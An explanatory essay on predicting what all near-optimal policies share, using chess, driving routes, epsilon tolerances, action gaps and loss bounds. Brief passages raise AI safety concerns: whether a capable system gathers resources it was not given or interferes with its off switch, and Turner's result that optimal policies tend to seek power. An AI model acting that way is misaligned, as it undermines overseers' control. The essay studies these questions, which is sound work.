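# Predicting what all near-optimal policies share

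## Predicting an agent's result without predicting its moves

An optimizer is an agent or process that selects what it does by how well the results serve a goal. Examples include a chess champion and a computer program that searches for the cheapest bridge design. A forecaster who knows less than an optimizer, or reasons less well, usually cannot predict the actions it will take. Many courses of action may serve the goal about equally well, and identifying the one the optimizer will follow can take more skill or information than the forecaster has. But the forecaster can sometimes predict with confidence where the optimizer will end up, or what it will have to do on any good route there. Researchers in AI safety study such forecasts because they expect people to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

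Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes a weak chess player considering a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Asked to predict either man's next move, the weak player can only look for the best move with a weak player's knowledge, and so gives the same answer for both. The weak player can still believe that Kasparov is the better player. According to Yudkowsky, this belief is about how the game will end, and it means putting more probability on final positions that count as wins for Kasparov. That class of positions is enormous and vague, but an equally enormous class would prove the weak player wrong, so the belief has content.

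The other case is a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose local friend is driving them to the airport. At each junction, the visitor has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but still expects to arrive at the airport. The visitor would expect this just as firmly if the friend lived in another part of town.

In both cases the predictor needs to know what the agent wants, which is to win for Kasparov and to get the visitor to the flight for the friend. The predictor must also believe that the agent is competent in that particular setting, since a good planner who didn't know the streets might miss the flight. The visitor doesn't need the map, the starting point or any detail of what the friend knows about the city. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a coin that someone turns over once a minute. Anyone can work out which face will show after a hundred minutes without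 picturing the hundred turns, but the same rule also gives the face at minute 37. The visitor's model of the friend predicts the destination but not the route taken at each junction.

### Why the moves stay out of reach

If the spectator could predict Kasparov's move in every position, they could play those moves themselves and be as strong as Kasparov. A weaker player therefore cannot have this ability. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, states the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write about a superhuman mind. The editor John Campbell wrote in his rejection letter, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

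The rule applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, an ordinary adult can learn the best replies, and no opponent can improve on them. A reader of the Arbital entry raised a different objection, about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. A patient person could in principle work through its program on paper and obtain its exact moves. This is true, and it is why the entry's claim is limited to prediction without the aid of a machine. But that person would be running the stronger player, not forecasting it, and the calculations would take longer than a human lifetime.

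The argument also does not work in reverse. Someone as strong as Kasparov still could not name Kasparov's moves, because a position often offers several good ones and a player may choose among them out of habit or mood. In the airport case, the passenger may be as clever as the driver and lack only the map. Even with the map, the passenger could not say which of two equally fast routes the driver will take. More skill and information remove some of a predictor's uncertainty about actions, but not the part that comes from ties.

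Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names the state of being less confident about a sufficiently capable agent's exact actions but more confident about their final outcome. In the entry's thought experiment, a person assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make in each chess position. A second machine, RandomBlue, plays by drawing its moves at random from those probabilities. The person's move-by-move forecasts are the same for both machines, but the person expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unlikely move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something the person missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

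The moves of a chess game determine its result, but a person's beliefs about the result need not follow from their beliefs about the moves, because no human can trace the consequences of the rules through all possible games. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, makes this point with Stockfish 17, a current chess program. A stronger player knows more about the possible games, so its surprising move is evidence about consequences that the weaker player had not worked out.

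Vingean uncertainty therefore depends on the observer as well as the agent. Abram Demski's essay *Vingean agency* imagines Bob, who thinks that Alice knows everything he knows and more, so he can understand her only as a force that pushes toward her goals. If Bob's understanding overtakes Alice's, this view of her stops being useful, and with a large enough lead he can simply calculate what she will do. Demski knows roughly how ants find the food in a kitchen, for example, but finds it easier to assume that they will find it.

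None of this conflicts with the impossibility result in Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). According to that result, nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives. This does not rule out forecasting outcomes.

### Thermostats and pinballs

Some of Yudkowsky's first readers thought the post made too much of this. One of them, signing as Richard, gave the example of a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, the room's temperature is predictable indefinitely, but the times when the heating will switch on are not, because they depend on the weather and how many people are in the room. Richard wrote that every control system behaves this way, including drivers and chess champions. The result is steady because the system chooses each action to produce it under the current circumstances. He saw nothing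 mysterious in our not knowing how Kasparov does this.

This account of the pattern seems right, and it doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's argument. The thermostat and the driver differ in how much can change before the forecast fails. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for this. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that the odds reverse, and the mouse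 learns of it, the mouse will head left.

A thermostat fails this test. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) in the same way, because the training process adapts while the finished policy is frozen. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a thermostat, whose only model of heat is implicit in its design, and a self-driving car, which represents how steering and braking will change its position. This matters a great deal for prediction, since the forecast of 20°C is good only in conditions the designers provided for, whereas the forecast of arrival at the airport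 can hold even when a road is closed that neither passenger nor driver had foreseen.

A reader called Nominull had a sharper complaint, that by this reasoning gravity would count as intelligent too. Nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everybody knows that it will finish in the hole at the bottom.

One of several people who replied pointed out that the forecast about the ball does rest on intermediate steps, but very easy ones. At almost every point the ball tends downward, so it will keep descending until it can descend no further. If the rim of the hole were raised, the forecast would change. Another reply was close to the RandomBlue example. Someone who knows the probability of each bounce can work out that the ball reaches the bottom. The same person could not work out that Kasparov wins from their probabilities for each of his moves, and would also need to know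 that he is trying to win. This second reply depends on the limits of the person doing the calculation, because a being that could compute the whole game tree could predict Kasparov's win without any notion of trying.

Adding an obstacle gives a firmer way to distinguish an agent from a simple physical process. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* compares a ball rolling into a valley with the same setup plus a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If nothing interferes, the ball reaches the bottom in both cases. If a barrier blocks the slope, gravity leaves the ball resting against it, while a capable robot lifts the ball over. As another of Yudkowsky's readers put it, gravity does not let water flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. Flint still classes the valley without the robot as a weak optimizing system, because the ball returns to the bottom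 after a push. The two systems differ in degree, according to how many kinds of disturbance the result can survive.

There may be no single correct line between agents and other systems. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that for nearly all systems that turn inputs into outputs, whether they are meaningfully goal-directed depends on a reference point that the observer chooses arbitrarily. A forecast depends on the range of circumstances in which the result stays the same, and a predictor can study that range without first deciding whether a system such as a thermostat is an agent.

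### The vocabulary of decision problems

Describing more exactly what good courses of action have in common requires a few terms from the mathematics of decision-making. A small version of the airport drive is enough to introduce them. The house and a market are on one side of a river, and the airport is on the other. The driver can go from the house to the bridge, the tunnel or the market, and from the market to the bridge or back to the house. The bridge and the tunnel both lead straight to the airport, where the trip ends.

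A *state* is the agent's situation, here the car's location. An *action* is a choice open to the agent in that state, such as taking the road to the tunnel. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every state it could be in, including states it won't reach if its plan works. For example, the policy of a driver who plans to take the tunnel also covers what to do at the market. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a step is. In the example, the step that brings the car to the airport has a reward of 1, and every other step has a reward of 0.

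The rules of chess can supply the reward, but in other settings somebody has to construct it. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how language model developers collect people's preferences between pieces of text, train a separate reward model on those preferences to score any text, and then adjust the language model to produce text that scores higher.

The *value* of a policy is the total reward it is expected to earn, averaged over chance outcomes. For the mouse on the ice, with a reward of 1 for cheese, the value of heading right is 0.7. Many problems apply *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by a fixed discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. A reward on the first step counts in full, a reward of 1 on the second step counts as γ, the same reward on the third counts as γ²,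 and so on. The policies for the drive then compare as follows.

| Route from the house | Steps to the airport | Value if γ = 0.9 | Value if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Tunnel | 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Market, then bridge | 3 | 0.81 | 0.9801 |
| Back and forth between house and market | never arrives | 0 | 0 |

The bridge and tunnel routes have equal value, so even a passenger who has the map and knows that the driver is perfect cannot predict the first turn. The detour by the market is clearly worse when γ is 0.9 but hardly worse when γ is 0.99. Whether it counts as near-optimal depends on how large a shortfall in value we tolerate.

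### What there is to predict

The passenger in this example can only guess at a single action, such as whether the car will turn toward the tunnel, but can predict the end result, arrival at the airport, with near certainty. Yudkowsky's cases don't emphasize an intermediate kind of prediction, about a property of the whole course of action. Here, the passenger can predict that the car will cross the river. The bridge, the tunnel and the detour by the market all cross it, so the passenger can be as sure of the crossing as of the arrival without knowing how or when it will happen.

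An observer can sometimes predict something about how an agent will act without knowing its goal. Arbital describes explorers who find a huge alien machine. They do not know what it is for, but they might recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electrical power, and infer that the machine serves some purpose that needs power. The end result is much harder to predict without knowing the goal. For example, a passenger who does not know where the driver wants to go cannot say where the car will stop.

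The If Anyone Builds It site extends the Stockfish example to AI systems that act in the real world: the smarter a system is, the harder it is to predict its actions, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it is steering toward. This is reassuring only to people who know what that outcome is and like it. Much of what an AI system's overseers would want to know in advance is how it will get there, including whether it will gather resources it was not given and whether it will leave its off switch alone. Predicting its next action doesn't answer these questions, and a prediction of the final outcome may come too late to help. It is an open question whether people can predict an agent's course and result well enough to matter for safety when they know its goal only roughly and can count on it to pursue that goal well but not perfectly.

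## Near-optimal policies and the features they share

A predictor who can count on an agent to do well, but not necessarily perfectly, has to allow for every course of action that is good enough. Suppose a driver must cross an estuary and has five possible routes. The coast road, the valley road and the hill road all lead over the same bridge, and they are worth 100, 99 and 98 to the driver. The ferry is worth 96. A shortcut over the tidal sands, where cars often get stuck, is worth 40 on average. If the predictor knows these values and that the driver's plan falls at most 3 points short of the best one, then the plan must use one of the three roads. The predictor can therefore conclude that the driver will cross the bridge, without knowing which road the driver will take.

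To put this generally, take a reward function and a tolerance, written ε (epsilon). Let V* be the best possible value from the starting state, and V(π) the value of a policy π from the same state. The difference between them is the policy's *shortfall*. The *near-optimal set* contains every policy whose shortfall is at most ε:

V* − V(π) ≤ ε

A *shared feature* is a property that every policy in this set has. For drivers who do not choose at random, crossing the bridge is a shared feature when ε is 3, and taking the coast road is not.

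Researchers define near-optimal policies in slightly different ways. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning*, use the definition above for policies that do not randomize. Two doctoral theses, Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and Alexander Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), use stricter definitions that require a policy to come within ε of the best value from every situation, including those it would rarely or never meet. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, express the tolerance as a fraction of the best value.

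How strict a fixed ε is depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is multiplied by ten, ε must also grow tenfold for the same policies to qualify as near-optimal. Total rewards also grow when the discount factor γ is close to 1, because many more future steps count almost in full. For this reason, Turner's thesis measures the shortfall as an average per step.

The *Rashomon set* is a similar idea in machine learning, for models that classify or forecast. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as all the models of a given class whose error on the data is within ε of the best model's. Finding the whole set is generally intractable for neural networks, so the paper takes a pool of trained models and keeps those close to the best one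 there.

The best model in a pool may not be the best possible model, and anyone predicting a strong optimizer has the same problem. A person who had never heard of the bridge would think 96 was the best possible value and would confidently expect the driver to take the ferry. To predict a shared feature safely, the predictor needs some assurance about the options they have not thought of.

Shared features, as defined here, are features of behaviour. According to *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), several optimal policies for one objective typically visit different states or take different actions. The paper instead studies policies trained to copy the same expert. It first verifies that they behave identically, then looks for differences in their internal workings. Two agents that share every behavioural feature may still arrive at their actions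 in different ways.

### How the tolerance decides what is shared

Raising ε can add policies to the near-optimal set but cannot remove any. Turner's thesis states this as a lemma. A higher tolerance can therefore remove shared features but cannot create them. If every policy in the larger set crosses the bridge, so does every policy in the smaller set. But even if every policy in the smaller set crosses the bridge, a policy added by raising ε may take the ferry.

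The shortfall of the best policy that lacks a feature can be called the feature's margin. All near-optimal policies share the feature only as long as ε is smaller than this margin. The best way to avoid the bridge is the ferry, which falls 4 short, so crossing the bridge is a shared feature at ε = 3 but not at ε = 5. Taking the coast road has a margin of only 1, since the valley road is nearly as good, while staying off the sands has a margin of 60.

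For this calculation, the predictor needs only the value of the best plan and the value of the best plan without the feature, not a list of all the near-optimal policies, which could be enormous. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (van Greevenbroek, Grochowicz and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to a real problem. It maps European energy systems within 5% of the lowest cost and finds some investments that every design must include and many that planners can swap.

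When near-optimal policies don't all share a feature, a predictor can always find a vaguer one that they do share. At ε = 5, the near-optimal drivers no longer all cross the bridge, but they all take the bridge or the ferry. At ε = 60, they all take the bridge, the ferry or the sands, but so does anyone who makes the trip, so this forecast cannot be wrong and gives no information. A shared feature is informative to the extent that it rules out behavior, and the natural way to judge this is to compare it with what the predictor would have expected of an agent that was not pursuing the goal.

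A shared feature can also be too specific to be useful. The most specific feature that all near-optimal policies share is membership of the near-optimal set. It rules out every policy that is not near-optimal, but a predictor who knows only this still has to work out what the policies in the set do. A useful feature rules something out and is simple enough for the predictor to establish without solving the agent's whole problem.

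### All policies, most policies and many goals

"An optimizer would cross the bridge" can mean that all near-optimal policies for the driver's goal cross it, that most of them do, or that crossing it serves many different goals. These claims need different evidence.

A claim about all near-optimal policies needs no probabilities. The forecast is correct whichever of these policies the driver has, so the driver's habits and moods don't matter. A single near-optimal policy without the feature refutes the claim.

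A claim about most near-optimal policies requires some way of weighting them. At ε = 5, three of the four acceptable routes cross the bridge, so weighting the routes equally gives a 75% probability that the driver crosses it. If the ferry company ran ten boats from ten piers, with each route worth 96, the same method would give a probability of three in thirteen, although nothing about the driver would have changed.

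Counting complete policies can give yet another answer, because a policy also covers states that the agent never reaches. Suppose the terminal in the one-ferry example has ten queues, only one of which reaches the boat in time. A policy of taking the ferry must choose that queue, so only one such policy is acceptable. A policy of taking any of the three roads can name any of the ten queues, because the driver will never be in the terminal. By this count, 30 of the 31 acceptable policies cross the bridge. Al-Marjani and colleagues make the same point about exactly optimal policies. Even when only one pattern of visits is optimal, any number of actions can be optimal in the states outside it.

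We can't infer much about a real driver from either count. A sensible weighting would reflect how the agent got its policy, which for a trained system means the training process. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* similarly notes that its pools of models contain only the near-optimal models that the chosen training procedures can reach. The proportion of policies with a feature can also rise or fall as ε increases. If two more roads worth 95 led over the bridge, raising ε from 4 to 5 would increase the proportion of routes that cross it from three in four to five in six.

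Claims about what is optimal across many goals are useful to predictors who do not know the reward function, but these claims require a weighting over goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from any reward function, form all the versions that reassign its rewards among the states, and ask which action is optimal for more of these versions. They acknowledge in a footnote that their use of "most" gives every version equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. A claim of this kind doesn't settle what happens under any particular goal. For example, most people crossing the estuary may do best to stay off the sands, but someone who wants to photograph seals may do better to go onto them.

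Turner and colleagues count an action as optimal for a reward function if at least one optimal policy takes it. Under exact optimality, this is nearly the same as requiring all optimal policies to take it, because ties are rare when rewards vary continuously. When policies only need to be within some tolerance of optimal, many reward functions have several quite different near-optimal policies, and an action may belong to some but not others. Turner's thesis proves that if rewards lie between b and c, a tolerance of c − b per step makes every policy near-optimal for every reward function. It also proves that if one kind of behaviour is strictly more likely than another to be optimal, it is also strictly more likely to be near-optimal for some tolerance ε above zero. The thesis adds that this ε may be extremely small, so the results do not seem very practically interesting.

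### Drivers who choose at random

The forecast about the bridge assumed a driver who settles on one route, but many agents choose at random. A language model, for example, usually picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities. If the driver randomizes, the shortfall is the average of the routes' shortfalls, weighted by their probabilities. A driver who takes the ferry with probability f and otherwise the coast road has a shortfall of 4f, so at ε = 3 this driver is near-optimal as long as f is at most 0.75. If the driver instead mixes the coast road with the shortcut, taking the shortcut with probability s, the shortfall is 60s, and s can be at most 0.05.

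| Tolerance ε | Routes within the tolerance | Do all drivers who pick one route cross the bridge? | Highest probability of the ferry | Highest probability of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coast road | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | Coast and valley roads | Yes | 25% | 1.7% |
| 3 | All three roads | Yes | 75% | 5% |
| 5 | Three roads and ferry | No | 100% | 8.3% |
| 60 | All five | No | 100% | 100% |

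A driver cannot reach both maximum probabilities at once, because all departures from the best route draw on the same tolerance. Taking the ferry on 30% of trips uses 1.2 of the 3 points, and the remaining 1.8 allow the shortcut on at most 3% of trips. If drivers can randomize, we can no longer be certain that they will cross the bridge at any tolerance above zero. At ε = 3 they share weaker features: each crosses the bridge with probability at least 25% and takes the shortcut with probability at most 5%.

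Forbidding the driver to randomize would not help much in a richer example. Suppose there is fog on one morning in twenty, which doesn't affect the value of any route, and the driver takes the shortcut in fog and the coast road otherwise. This policy involves no random choice, but its average shortfall is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so it is near-optimal at ε = 3. The earlier result was simple because the driver made only one decision and had nothing to observe beforehand.

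The size of the shortfall also depends on when it is measured. The driver in the fog is 3 points short of the best before the weather is known, but 60 points short on a foggy morning. Leike notes in his thesis that a policy with the best possible value at the start takes an optimal action in every situation it can reach, but a policy within ε of the best at the start can be more than ε below the best later. *Gap-Dependent Unsupervised Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same effect in a proof. It constructs a problem in which the agent reaches a certain state with probability ε/ρ, and a wrong action there lowers the value by ρ/2. Always choosing wrongly in that state therefore lowers the expected value at the start by only ε/2, however large ρ is.

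The stricter definition requires a policy to be near-optimal from every state, so it excludes the driver who is reckless in fog. But a predictor would need evidence that a policy meets it. A good average score over ordinary conditions is evidence only that the policy meets the weaker definition, and it provides very little information about rare conditions. If a state comes up on one trip in a hundred, an average shortfall of 3 could come from a shortfall of 300 in that state, which is more than the whole trip is worth.

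### How the losses add up

Most agents make many decisions, and each can cost something. The *action loss* is the value that an agent gives up by taking a certain action instead of the best one and acting optimally afterwards. Write V*(s) for the best possible value from a state s, and Q*(s, a) for the value of taking action a in that state and then acting optimally. The action loss is then

L(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

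It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The *performance difference lemma* connects these single losses to the shortfall of the whole policy. If L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on are the losses of the successive actions that the policy takes, then

V* − V(π) = expected value of (L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …)

The general lemma compares any two policies. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). The version above, in which one policy is optimal, follows from an identity that Si and Wei prove for recommender systems in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026). They split each loss into two parts, one from leaving good items off the list and one from choosing badly among the items that remain.

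The proof works by cancellation, as in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025). On average, an action's loss equals the best value available before the action, minus its reward, minus γ times the best value available afterwards. In the sum of discounted losses, the best value available after each action is subtracted and then added back as the best value available before the next action, so these terms cancel. This leaves the best value at the start minus the policy's discounted rewards, which is the shortfall.

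We can check this on the airport drive from the previous section. With γ = 0.9, the best value from both the house and the market is 0.9, since each is two steps from the airport. Driving from the house to the market has Q* = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so its loss is 0.09. A driver who detours by the market incurs this loss once, which matches the detour's shortfall of 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. A driver who keeps going back and forth between the house and the market loses 0.09 at every step, for a discounted sum of 0.09 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, the entire value of the trip.

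Si and Wei define the near-optimal actions in a state as those whose loss is at most ε. With ε = 0.1, each of that driver's moves back and forth is near-optimal, but the driver never arrives. The same is true with γ = 0.99, where the loss per move is only 0.0099. In general, a policy made up entirely of near-optimal actions can have a shortfall as large as ε/(1 − γ).

Milani Fard and Pineau met this problem when they designed software to advise doctors. Several treatments often give almost the same result, so they wanted the software to offer a choice at each stage, so that doctors could consider side effects or a patient's preferences. In a small random problem with five states and four actions, a tolerance of a few per cent already allowed several actions in each state. They also found that two sets of options could each be safe, whatever the doctor chose, but unsafe when combined, because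 an option added at one stage may use up the tolerance that an option at another stage would need.

A shared feature may therefore concern a combination of actions rather than any single action. Suppose a journey has two junctions, each with a detour that lowers the total reward by 2, and ε is 3. A near-optimal driver who doesn't randomize may take either detour, but not both. Avoiding at least one detour is then a shared feature, but avoiding a particular one is not.

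### How often an agent can make a costly choice

Since no action loss is negative, the lemma limits how often a near-optimal agent can take expensive actions. Pick a threshold g, and let N be the expected number of times that the agent takes an action with a loss of g or more, with an action after t steps counting as γᵗ. These actions alone contribute at least g × N to the shortfall, and the shortfall is at most ε. Therefore

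N ≤ ε/g

For the estuary at ε = 3, the bound is 3/4 for the ferry and 3/60 for the shortcut. These match the figures in the table, so the bound is as tight as it can be in that example. If g is smaller than ε, the bound is above 1 and doesn't help predict a one-off choice. It becomes informative when g is many times ε. For example, without discounting, an agent within 1 point of the best can be expected to make a 100-point mistake at most once in a hundred runs.

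With discounting, the guarantee weakens over time because later losses count for less. If γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and g = 10, the discounted count of actions with a loss of at least g is at most 0.1, and the ordinary expected number in the first hundred steps is at most about 0.27. But after 700 steps, an agent could take an action with a loss of 10 at every step forever and still be within the tolerance. The stricter definition, which requires a policy to be within ε of the best from every state, removes this problem too. In every state, however late or unusual, such a policy has a probability of at most ε/g of choosing an action with a loss of g or more.

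The bound also limits only the average number of serious mistakes, so they may come in clusters. An expected count of 0.1 is compatible with an agent that behaves perfectly on 99 of 100 runs and makes ten serious mistakes on the other.

### When a single action is predictable

The bound implies that a predictor can forecast an individual action when every alternative has a much lower value. Reinforcement learning researchers call the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state the *action gap*. It is zero exactly when there is a tie (Kolomeytsev, 2026, *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*). At the estuary the action gap is 1, because the valley road is almost as good as the coast road, so the choice of road is unpredictable at ε = 3. The bridge is more predictable because a margin of 4 separates the roads, as a group, from the ferry.

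Even a weak chess player can predict some of Kasparov's moves when the action gap is large. If Kasparov is in check and only one reply avoids mate, he will play it. Vinge's Principle is compatible with easy exceptions like this one. But the weak player has to judge the gap correctly, and giving up a queen looks like a very large loss to someone who doesn't see the forced win that follows.

Most research on the action gap is about learning, where the same trade-off appears. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that when the gap between two actions is larger, a learner loses more value by choosing the wrong one but is less likely to confuse them.

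The average loss can shrink faster than the errors in a learner's value estimates. Suppose that the estimate of each action's value is off by at most Λ (lambda). The learner can then prefer the wrong action only if the true gap between the two actions' values is at most 2Λ. If the share of states with such small positive gaps shrinks in proportion to Λ, and the loss in each is at most 2Λ, then the average loss per decision shrinks in proportion to Λ², so halving the errors cuts the loss to a quarter. Kolomeytsev proves a general bound of this kind and gives a one-step example showing that its exponent cannot be improved.

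A predictor can therefore expect a competent but imperfect agent to make most of its mistakes where they matter least, so its actions will look erratic when options are nearly tied and dependable when the stakes are high. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes research by Schaul and colleagues in which ordinary training updates frequently changed the relative values that a network gave to different actions. When those values are close, such a change can reverse the agent's choice from one version to the next.

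The gap in an agent's estimates can differ from the true gap. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) changed the standard rule for learning action values to widen the estimated gap without changing the optimal policy. Agents that chose the action with the highest estimate then performed better, because small errors in the estimates were less likely to change which action they chose. Two agents with the same goal can therefore differ in how reliably they avoid the same mistake, even though the mistake would be equally bad for both.

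The action gap also measures the value lost by departing from the best action only once. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) objects that this doesn't capture the difference in value between two policies. It proposes a "policy gap" instead, which is the smallest difference in value between a policy and any other that acts differently in the given state. The driver who shuttles between the house and the market shows how much the two gaps can differ. A single trip to the market reduces value by 0.09, but a policy of always driving from the house to the market and from the market to the house reduces it by 0.9. If a small loss can recur many times, a near-optimal agent may incur it occasionally but not routinely.

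### Costs that fall on others

All these losses are measured in the agent's own reward, so the ε/g bound makes failures rare only when they greatly reduce that reward. It does not limit harm to others that leaves the reward unchanged. Suppose the coast road runs through a village where fast traffic endangers children, and the driver's reward depends only on journey time and the state of the car. Taking the coast road then has a loss of zero, and a near-optimal driver may take it every day. A perfect driver has to take it because it is the best route, so greater competence makes the harm more certain in this case.

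The bound shows how heavily the reward would have to penalize the harm to prevent it. Suppose the driver's employer deducts 10 points for each trip through the village. The coast road is now worth 90 and the valley road, now the best route, is worth 99, so taking the coast road through the village has a loss of 9. At ε = 3, a near-optimal driver may still take it on a third of trips. Cutting this to about one trip in twenty would take a 60-point deduction. The deduction also has to be part of the reward the driver is actually pursuing, which may differ from the one the employer wrote down.

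## Predicting final outcomes

The passenger who expects to reach the airport and the spectator who expects Kasparov to win both know the agent's goal, trust the agent to be near-optimal for it, and believe the goal is attainable despite bad luck and opposition. Together, these three premises put a lower limit on the probability of success.

Suppose the reward is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, with no discounting. The value of a policy is then its probability of success. Write p* for the highest success probability that any policy could achieve in the circumstances. A near-optimal policy falls at most ε short of this, so

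P(success) ≥ p* − ε

With ε = 0.02 and p* = 0.99, every near-optimal agent succeeds at least 97% of the time. With the same ε and p* = 0.55, every near-optimal agent succeeds between 53% and 55% of the time. Agents in the second case are just as close to optimal, and the predictor knows their chance of success to within two percentage points, but whether they succeed is almost as uncertain as a coin toss.

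The predictor can forecast success without knowing p* exactly. If the predictor knows one plan that works with probability q, then p* is at least q, and a near-optimal agent succeeds with probability at least q − ε. At the estuary, a person who had never heard of the bridge wrongly expected the driver to take the ferry. When the prediction is about success instead, not knowing about a better plan only makes the forecast too low. With ε = 2%, a passenger who knows one road that reaches the airport in time on 95% of days can expect to arrive in time with probability at least 93%, even if the driver takes another road.

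Most agents care about more than one thing. Suppose success is worth M to the agent, and everything else it cares about adds between 0 and c. The best policy is worth at least Mp*, and a policy that succeeds with probability P is worth at most MP + c. A near-optimal policy therefore has

P ≥ p* − (ε + c)/M

For a driver who values arrival at 100 and scenery at up to 10, with ε = 2, the arrival probability could be as much as 12 percentage points below p*. If the scenery were worth up to 100, the bound would guarantee nothing. Predicting the outcome from the agent's goal therefore requires knowing how much that goal matters to the agent compared with its other goals.

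Predictors rarely know ε either, but an agent's track record can partly substitute for it. If an agent has succeeded in all 100 similar cases, its failure rate is probably below 3%, because an agent that failed 3% of the time would succeed 100 times in a row less than 5% of the time. But this is evidence only about cases like the past ones. Knowing that an agent is near-optimal is more useful when circumstances change, because a near-optimal agent will find another way to the goal if there is one.

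### Opponents

In a contest, p* depends on the opponent. Against a beginner at chess, p* for winning is close to 1. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, nobody can beat a perfect opponent, so p* against one is 0. Every policy is then near-optimal, and the bound gives no information.

Elo ratings, which chess federations use to measure players' strength, turn this into numbers. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

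E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so an expected score of 0.76 could mean winning 76% of games and losing the rest, or winning 52% and drawing the rest. A player with an expected score of E has at least a 2E − 1 probability of winning.

The Elo formula slightly overestimates the favourite's score. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared it with 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010. Players with a 240-point advantage scored about 76%, while the formula predicts 80%. Multiplying every rating gap by 5/6 made the formula fit well. At gaps of 700 to 900 points, favourites scored between 98% and 100%.

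| Rating gap | Expected score | Lowest possible chance of winning | Expected score with the 5/6 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Upsets can happen even with the largest gaps between players. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) presents a game in which Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, beat the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko, who had missed several strong attacking chances. Such upsets are compatible with a 99% forecast as long as they happen about 1% of the time.

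The stronger player doesn't have to be near-perfect. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, the chess program Stockfish is rated about 3700, over 800 points above the human record of 2882, but misjudges some positions that people can easily evaluate. Stockfish's play may be far from perfect and still score within a small ε of the best possible result against a human, because people seldom exploit its mistakes.

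### How large a handicap changes the result

Chess also allows a direct test of the premise that the goal is attainable. Developers of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero have trained versions of it for odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. The results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The times are each player's starting allowance plus the time added for every move.

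| Engine plays without | Time per player | Human opponents | Engine's wins, draws and losses | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | 6, 4, 0 | 80% |
| Knight | Longer | Awonder Liang | 0, 3, 1 | 38% |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
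| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Club field, average rating 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

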